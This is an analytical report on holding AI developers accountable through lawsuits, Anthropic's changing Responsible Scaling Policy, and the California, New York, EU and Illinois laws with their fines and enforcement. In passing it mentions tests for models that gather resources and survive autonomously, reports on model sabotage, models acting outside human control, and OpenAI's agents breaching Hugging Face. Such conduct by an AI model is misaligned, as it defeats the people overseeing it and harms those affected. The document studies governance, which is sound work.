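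A method that usually works can still be inadequate for the worst cases. Posner supposes that lawsuits prevent 99% of building collapses, while criminal punishment prevents only 10% of drug offences. The remaining 1% of collapses could do more damage than all the drug offences that punishment failed to stop, which would justify a building code if the code cost less than the collapses it prevented. But even where prevention would be valuable, AI regulators often lack the knowledge to write good rules.

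Harm spread thinly across many people is easier to put right but may never reach a court. If an AI shopping assistant led ten million people to overpay by $20 each, the total loss would be $200 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $20. A class action, in which one case covers many victims, could combine the claims. If there were only a 2% chance of that happening, the developer's expected payment would be $4 million. To restore the developer's full incentive to prevent the harm, a court would have to multiply the damages by 50, to $10 billion, which many developers could not pay. A regulator has an advantage here because it can fine the developer without waiting for a victim to sue.

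The worst problem for ordinary lawsuits is harm that nobody can trace. Posner's example is radiation that increases the number of cancers in a population when no test can show which patients would have become ill anyway. Suppose 1,000 users of a medical assistant would have had strokes anyway, and its bad advice raises the number to 1,100. The chance that the advice caused any one patient's stroke is about 9%. Courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 1,100 claims could fail and the developer would pay nothing for the 100 extra strokes. Paying each patient 9% of their loss would make the total about right, and Posner accepts that class actions for probabilistic injury could solve the problem in principle.

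AI developers may be easier to hold liable than polluters in one respect, because the developer of a hosted assistant can keep a record of what the assistant told each user. The record could show which patients the assistant advised to stop their medicine, but not whether a particular patient would have stopped anyway. The developer may have no record if the patient used a copy of the model running on somebody else's computer.

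### Does the threat of paying change behaviour?

Most of the evidence comes from American medicine, where many states have limited the compensation injured patients can receive. Researchers can compare hospitals in those states with hospitals elsewhere, before and after the limits took effect. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that caps on non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. An earlier version of the study compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that did not, and estimated the increase at 10% to 15%. The additional injuries appeared gradually and were usually not fatal.

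*Big Data and Deterrence* (Engstrom, 2015) reviewed that version and called the result surprising because the threat to doctors is so weak. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue. Most doctors have insurance, and a doctor's claims record typically doesn't affect the premium. The reviewed study also used hospital billing records, which miss some injuries, and another change in the same states could have caused the increase.

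*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a broader survey of the research, reaches a different conclusion. It assessed more than 100 pieces of evidence and found that caps on non-economic damages tended to reduce spending and the quantity of most services without generally making patients worse off. That suggests doctors had been providing unnecessary care to protect themselves from lawsuits. One study in the survey found that doctors on military bases carried out fewer diagnostic procedures on active-duty patients, who cannot sue for malpractice. Liability changes what doctors do, but the survey gives little reason to think it makes patients much safer.

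The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in limiting malpractice claims, paid for the survey. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study finding no effect may be too imprecise to detect one. Engstrom adds that earlier research focused on deaths and the period just after a reform, so it could have missed the slower, less serious harm that Zabinski and Black report. Evidence on cars is equally unsettled. Some researchers found more deaths in New Zealand and Quebec after drivers stopped being liable for the injuries they caused, while studies of American states with no-fault insurance found no effect.

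Pollution gives a closer comparison with AI developers, because companies decide how much to spend on safety. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Some regional courts had already applied a similar standard, so the ruling changed the law in only part of the country. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries in the affected regions with those elsewhere and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents had gained protection. Companies had invested less in pollution controls, and Akey and Appel found no evidence that production had changed. The increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts.

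Another study of chemical companies links each additional layer of corporate structure to 39% more toxic emissions (described by the Strategic Management Society in *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*). This evidence is weaker because companies with dirtier operations may choose to have more layers. Still, the two studies together give regulators a reason to watch for AI developers that put their riskiest products into thinly funded subsidiaries.

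A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover, and insurers set premiums partly on a driller's safety history, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small companies' environmental records improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. A similar requirement for AI could also shift business towards the largest developers, but this shift would improve safety only if they were more careful than smaller ones.

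## Safety promises companies make to themselves

Regulators, courts and insurers put pressure on developers from outside, but a developer can also try to restrain itself. In September 2023, before any of the AI laws described above had passed, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to stop training more powerful models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. No law required this promise, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. The policy covered catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which are the harms that lawsuits do least to deter. It would not cover the medicine case.

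Other developers copied the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven more companies with similar frameworks and describes them as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's policy is the oldest, so it offers the longest record of what happens to such a promise. By July 2026 the policy was in its ninth version and no longer included the promise to pause.

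### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model has capability X, the company will have safeguards Y in place or pause work on the model. The company sets these terms before it knows which model will have that capability.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Its models in 2023 needed only level 2. Level 3 would apply to any model that substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and survive on its own. Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them before it could train such a model. World-class experts also had to try and fail to get dangerous help from the model before anyone could use it, including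 Anthropic's own staff.

The tests had to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic promised to test every three months, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the warning signs to appear at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly missed the warning at one test could have up to four times as much effective compute by the next, which would still be about a third below the dangerous level.

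Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready. If they were ready, it would switch them on and continue. If the investigation found a false alarm, the company could write better tests and resume training; otherwise it had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights and executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

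### The case for and against binding oneself

By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has paid for the training, its staff want to launch it, and a rival may be about to launch its own. The company can think more clearly about acceptable risk a year earlier, when it doesn't yet know which product the answer will delay. A published limit also gives outsiders something to check. If the company exceeds it, critics only have to show that a promised safeguard was missing, not that the release was unwise.

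A public promise can also settle arguments inside a company. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with the development of its classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, has explained that the classifiers took more than good research. Engineers had to build them into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners offering the models on their own platforms had to run the same checks. Most of these people had other priorities, and the policy made it clear to them that the classifiers mattered. Anthropic is judging its own success, but Karnofsky's account deserves some weight because he disliked much of the old policy.

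The main difficulty is that a company makes these promises when it knows least. Anthropic points out that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023, while by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Kaplow's reasoning about the cost of rules suggests a further problem, because a company may cross each capability threshold only once and so get little repeated use from the work of defining it. But Kaplow was comparing the costs of drafting and applying a requirement. A pre-commitment is meant to help a company resist temptation, and one difficult decision may be enough to justify it.

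Rivals are another problem. If a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the public may face the same dangers from less careful companies, and the developer that paused may lose its influence over the technology. This argument suits any company that wants to continue, but it could still be right. How strong it is depends on how close the rivals are and whether a pause would persuade governments to act. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted a collective response.

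Finally, a company can rewrite a promise it made to itself. Nobody could refuse changes to Anthropic's policy the way a customer can refuse changes to a signed contract. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects members of the board. The policy also entitled the Trust to see the company's safety findings.

### From a pause to a report

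When Anthropic first set its safety restrictions in 2023, it said that it might loosen them substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. It added in a footnote that the risks from other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for its own to pose a catastrophic risk.

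Anthropic came close to accepting that excuse in the second version of its policy, published in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the wording, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the danger. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

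| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | No exception outside an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use equally strong temporary measures or, failing that, withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the risk and press for regulation |
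| 3.0 (February 2026) | Report the risk and explain why the benefits justify it | Anthropic does not promise to delay unless it has a clear lead |

In October 2024 Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a convincing case that a model was well below each threshold. It doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin, because nobody could yet measure it reliably. These are good reasons, and Schuett and colleagues likewise recommended loose requirements for testing. But they wanted outside experts to supervise how developers used that freedom, whereas Anthropic mostly supervised itself.

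Anthropic weakened its safety commitments twice in 2025, both times at awkward moments. In March, it withdrew its promise to define the tests for level 4 before building models that needed level 3. In May, it applied level 3 safeguards for the first time and also narrowed the level 3 security standard, so that it no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handled the weights. Anthropic argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from users who tricked the model than from a stolen copy. That may well be right, but a company that relaxes a standard just as it has to meet it will have trouble persuading outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

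Measuring the risk caused more trouble than drafting the policy. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as its policy required when it could not rule out a danger, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

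Something similar happened to Anthropic's threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the 2025 policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show in writing that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic recorded in its public log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out involved judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with one that did not include the threshold.

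### What replaced the pause

The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its level 3 protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights became a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic said it could not promise to follow it alone.

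Anthropic also began publishing two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the coming months and years. Anthropic describes these goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and not as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of its released models and of any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If part of its answer is that rivals' models are just as dangerous, it also has to compare its safeguards with theirs and say what it has done to get governments to act.

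In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop if it lacked the right safeguards. Its 2026 policy allows it to continue but commits it to explaining itself. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic now gives a fuller account of its conduct but faces fewer consequences if that account is bad.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether either situation applies, because competitors don't publish what they know about their unreleased models. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when it could do so at a similar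 cost, but it doesn't commit to delaying in the meantime.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of Anthropic's starting point. The company used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if other developers did not follow. It now promises weaker safeguards and will raise them if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeatedly between April and July 2026. In April it added a statement that it could pause whenever it thought fit, which it had already been free to do. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside reviews, and in May it revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. It also narrows guaranteed access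 to the full text from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

Anthropic has found it particularly hard to define when AI has automated AI research. In February it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April it explained that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in how much researchers get done. The July version covers both models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost and a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

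Anthropic also had to decide what to do if AI was speeding up research while something else slowed it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI, but AI kept it at ninefold. Anthropic would not treat the second test as met, despite AI's large effect, because the overall pace had not risen. This choice is defensible because the company says it wants to detect runaway acceleration. Still, Anthropic needed three attempts in five months to define a threshold that several of its strongest promises depend on.

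### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He came to believe that the high thresholds were making it harder for the company to be honest about its models. Once a model crossed one, Anthropic would need defences against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to build them in time without stopping AI development, possibly for years. Everyone assessing a model therefore knew that an unwelcome finding could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

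He also doubts that stopping alone would have helped. A company may be unable to show that its model is safe long before it can persuade anyone else that the model is dangerous. He expects that if it paused during that period, rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity and politicians would see a false alarm. He thinks difficult but achievable public goals get more work done. The level 3 protections against misuse were such a goal, but the level 4 plans left staff to choose between projects unlikely to succeed and routine improvements.

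The point about honesty is a persuasive criticism of the old policy, but the new policy was not the only possible remedy. The conflict arose because the company making a finding would also bear its consequences. Anthropic made the consequences of an unwelcome finding less severe. It could instead have given someone else more of the decision, but it has done so only slightly. An outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic says that no established organisations do this kind of work. Williams and Freund reply that a firm promise to use such organisations would encourage people to set them up, and that until then Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework".

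### What critics had relied on

Many of the critics agree with Karnofsky that the old policy could not have worked, but object that Anthropic benefited from a promise that other people took seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026) collects their complaints and the replies of Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that it should still face consequences for breaking them.

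Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an earlier exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had rebuked a critic for doubting this and called the conditions for a pause "very clear". Hubinger later said that he had been describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, accused the company and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate.

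Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that much of the original text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he rejected the idea that it had been a way to avoid regulation, saying the company had hoped that successful voluntary commitments would later become law. He also observed that no version of the policy defined "commitment". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn.

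It was reasonable to read Anthropic's promise to pause as firm, even though, as the company's defenders can point out, the policy always provided for its own amendment. In the 2023 text, Anthropic told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and the only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, called the promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

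Williams and Freund, who give their own views and not GovAI's, were negative at first but became more positive. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They are less troubled than some critics because they never thought a pause was likely. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and invoked the exception when the time came, or withdrawn it openly, and they prefer the last option. They consider the Risk Reports a real advance, particularly because the reports cover models that the company uses only internally.

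They also list promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability. Neither would have put it far behind its competitors, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

### Who inside the company can object

People inside a company may be able to enforce a promise that outsiders cannot. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it, then send their decision to the board and the Trust. But when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report themselves. A stronger check is sensible here because that argument could justify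 almost anything.

The Trust already elected members of the board, but it gained its powers over outside reviews only in April 2026. It can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, it approves the reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. The policy gives it no general power to veto a release. Anthropic must consult the Trust before changing the policy, but does not need its consent.

Employees, who may notice a breach before any director does, can report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among those who can receive it. The company has to investigate each report, protect whoever made it from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company,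 to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Sharing full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees makes this channel more useful, since staff can only challenge a misleading public version if they know what it leaves out.

All these people depend on Anthropic in some way, except the trustees and some of the directors. An outside firm reviews the company's compliance about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its decisions were good. In the medicine case, such a reviewer would confirm that the developer had run the tests.

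### Whether Anthropic kept its word

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and reported four failures to meet its exact terms. It had completed one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified tasks without first updating the policy, which it said was ambiguous on the point. Some tests had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times. It had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold safety margin. The company judged that none of this created more than minimal risk.

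Testing three days late hardly matters, but leaving out basic techniques could make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic corrected the second problem by starting to keep track of the missing techniques, but it responded to the late tests and the missing margin by changing its policy. The old rules may have been poor, as Anthropic argued, but a company that can rewrite its rules after breaking them will often conclude that the rules were at fault.

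This review was possible only because the 2023 policy was precise enough for anyone with the dates to tell that a test was three days late. A roadmap of non-binding goals is harder to break. By April 2026 Anthropic had reported meeting two of those goals: launching some unconventional research projects on security, and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects, which will be a better test because a company can launch a project that never works.

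### Reputation as the penalty

Mowshowitz argues that public anger was always the means of enforcing the policy, so Anthropic could hardly cite it as a reason to give up firm promises. The prospect of that anger seems to have had some effect, since the rewrite took a year after Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025. Within six weeks of the new version appearing, readers' comments led Anthropic to clarify two passages, but neither clarification brought back the promise to pause.

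A damaged reputation hurts a company only among people whose goodwill it still needs. Anthropic gained recruits and some trust when it made the promise, and most of those recruits had already joined before the company withdrew it. Critics can warn future recruits, but they can't take back what the company has already gained.

The penalty also falls unevenly. One reader of Mowshowitz's article complained that people concerned about AI safety were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. Developers can avoid this kind of criticism by promising nothing, so it can encourage them to be vague. Karnofsky hopes that outsiders will instead compare the quality of what companies publish, and that a good Risk Report from one will embarrass the others into matching it. That could work without any promises,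 provided that enough readers can tell a good report from a bad one.

Anthropic now deals with its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Under California's SB 53, a company that departs from its published framework risks a fine as well as bad publicity.

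## Laws that hold companies to written safety plans

SB 53 adds a fine, but the company still writes most of the plan that the law enforces, as it did under voluntary policies such as Anthropic's. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the EU has combined the same approach with much stronger powers for its regulator.

The duty to publish a plan is a rule, but the company uses its own judgement about what to put in it. Once the plan is public it binds the company, but how strictly depends on the wording. If a developer writes that outside experts will test every new model for at least four weeks before release, it has made a rule for itself, and the Attorney General can prove a breach by showing that the testing was shorter. If it promises "appropriate external testing" instead, the Attorney General has to persuade a court that the testing was inappropriate. Two companies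 could therefore do the same thing, and only the one with the more precise plan would have broken the law.

Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind the Californian law in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting it into practice. Legislating early may lock in poor rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Companies have much of the expertise, so California lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that legislators can use later. Schuett and colleagues recommended much the same sequence, provided somebody competent was checking.

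### The three laws side by side

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law as enacted, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets out the amended RAISE Act. A company that declines to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
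|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; the heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What companies must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | The same, but the framework must describe the company's methods "in detail" | A summary of training data; under the Code, also summaries of safety documents where these help to reduce systemic risk |
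| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from having good reason to believe one occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the Act itself | Under the EU's general whistleblower directive, with a confidential channel to the AI Office |
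| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | None | None on safety grounds | Yes, including recall |
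| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers took effect on schedule. But the EU postponed other parts of the Act. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the EU moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

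Under these laws, only the EU can take a dangerous model off the market. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk. In California and New York, a developer that breaks its own plan could pay the penalty and keep the model on the market, unless officials found grounds to stop it in another law.

New York comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not safety. The office can charge a company that fails to file $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the costs. The office's guaranteed funding and power to write further rules are probably more useful than the disclosure statement, although the Act mentions only reporting and publication as subjects for new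 requirements.

The laws also differ in who can read the plan. In California and New York, the public can read it, except for passages the company removes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years. In the EU, companies that have signed the Code send the full documents to the AI Office and may publish only a summary, or nothing. European officials can therefore learn more than Californian ones, but European journalists and researchers may have less to check.

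New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's and harder to postpone. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" a critical safety incident. The law doesn't define discovery, so a company could argue that it was still investigating. New York's period starts as soon as the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. However, both states use the same narrow definition of an incident, and neither deadline applies to harm outside it.

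SB 53 gives strong protection to a small group of employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility, excluding contractors, among others. Other employees, such as engineers on a product team, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law and may not cover a danger that breaks no law. This gap is serious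 because, without inspections, employees are the most likely to notice that a company has departed from its plan.

Smaller frontier developers, which have trained a model above the computing threshold but earn less than $500 million a year, must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents. However, the penalty clauses in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers.

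### Enforcement so far

The European Commission used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

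The Commission had announced no fine or recall under these powers by early December. It may lack the staff to use them widely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. That is about one person for each company that received questions.

California has not publicly announced any penalties under SB 53 either. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into how OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face that summer. State emergency officials had said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Bonta could still look for a violation, because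 OpenAI has to follow its own framework, which must cover risks from models it uses internally.

The wording of the framework could decide such a case. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the text was ambiguous. If a court accepted that reading, it would find that OpenAI had complied. An ambiguous plan therefore protects the company that wrote it, unless courts interpret unclear promises against the writer, as they often do with contracts.

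### What the fines mean to Anthropic

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is about $185 million a day.

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, maximum per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
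| EU, 3% of a year's turnover at the third-quarter rate | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

A fine of $1 million gives a company of Anthropic's size almost no financial reason to keep an expensive promise. Suppose Anthropic had promised a test that would delay a release by a week, and the delay would cost it 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. If the company thought it had a 50% chance of being caught and fined the maximum, its expected fine for breaking the promise would be $500,000. California could count several violations in one episode, but it would have to count 26, each fined at the maximum, for the expected fine to match the cost of the delay.

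Legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill. Even the original maximum would have made little difference, since Anthropic earns $10 million in 78 minutes. A Senate bill that Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would instead charge up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reports. A violation that lasted a year could cost $91 million, or half a day of Anthropic's revenue. The daily charge would also give the company a reason to correct the problem quickly.

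The EU's fine is large enough to affect a decision, but the Act bases it on the previous financial year's revenue, and Anthropic's revenue has been growing very fast. In the third quarter of 2025, its revenue was only $1.4 billion. If the whole of 2025 had run at that rate, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million, less than Anthropic now earns in a day. A recall would cost a fast-growing company far more, because it would lose its current European sales.

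Companies have reasons to obey besides financial penalties. An investigation takes up executives' time and can expose embarrassing documents, customers may avoid a company that has broken safety law, and an injured person could cite the breach in a lawsuit. In California, these pressures may well matter more than the fine. But they depend on somebody discovering the breach, which is difficult under a law that provides no inspectors.

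### The company that writes itself an easy plan

A company can also avoid a fine by promising very little. SB 53 requires it only to describe how it "approaches" each of ten subjects, such as the use of outside evaluators. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company could apparently write that it uses outside evaluators when its managers think it useful, and still comply if it never used one.

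A company would break the law if its plan left out any of the ten subjects. It would also break the law by making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers can therefore see that a plan is weak, or has become weaker, and criticise the company.

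The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that holding companies to their written safety plans is not enough, because no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That is fair for US state laws but too broad for Europe. Companies that have signed the EU's Code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can test their models and order further safeguards.

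#### Outside audits

Supporters of SB 53 wanted it to require independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois has since become the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2028 to comply with the audit and framework requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum penalties match New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can seek them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

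Audits would fill the gap that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) identifies in California, where the Attorney General has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. They would do much less about easy plans, because an auditor who checks whether a company complies with its plan will give a good report to a company that promised little and did it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Californian legislators introduced bills in December 2026 to add independent oversight there too. How much these bills would help depends on whether the overseers could criticise the plan itself.

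#### Minimum standards set by government

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that developers still write their own plans, but that a federal regulator set minimum standards for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. Government examiners would check whether the company followed its plan and, separately, whether the plan was good enough. Private firms might eventually take over much of the first task, but ARI would never let the government delegate the second.

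The government could also halt a model's development or use in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A company that met all the standards could still be sued for harm, which keeps the combination of regulation and liability that Shavell favoured.

This answers the objection about easy plans, but the regulator would need to know what counts as adequate safety. ARI proposes basing the standards on developers' own best work, government testing and independent research, and revising them on a fixed cycle. It also says the public's safety margin should never fall from one cycle to the next. A regulator might have trouble measuring that margin reliably, which is the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its own sixfold margin.

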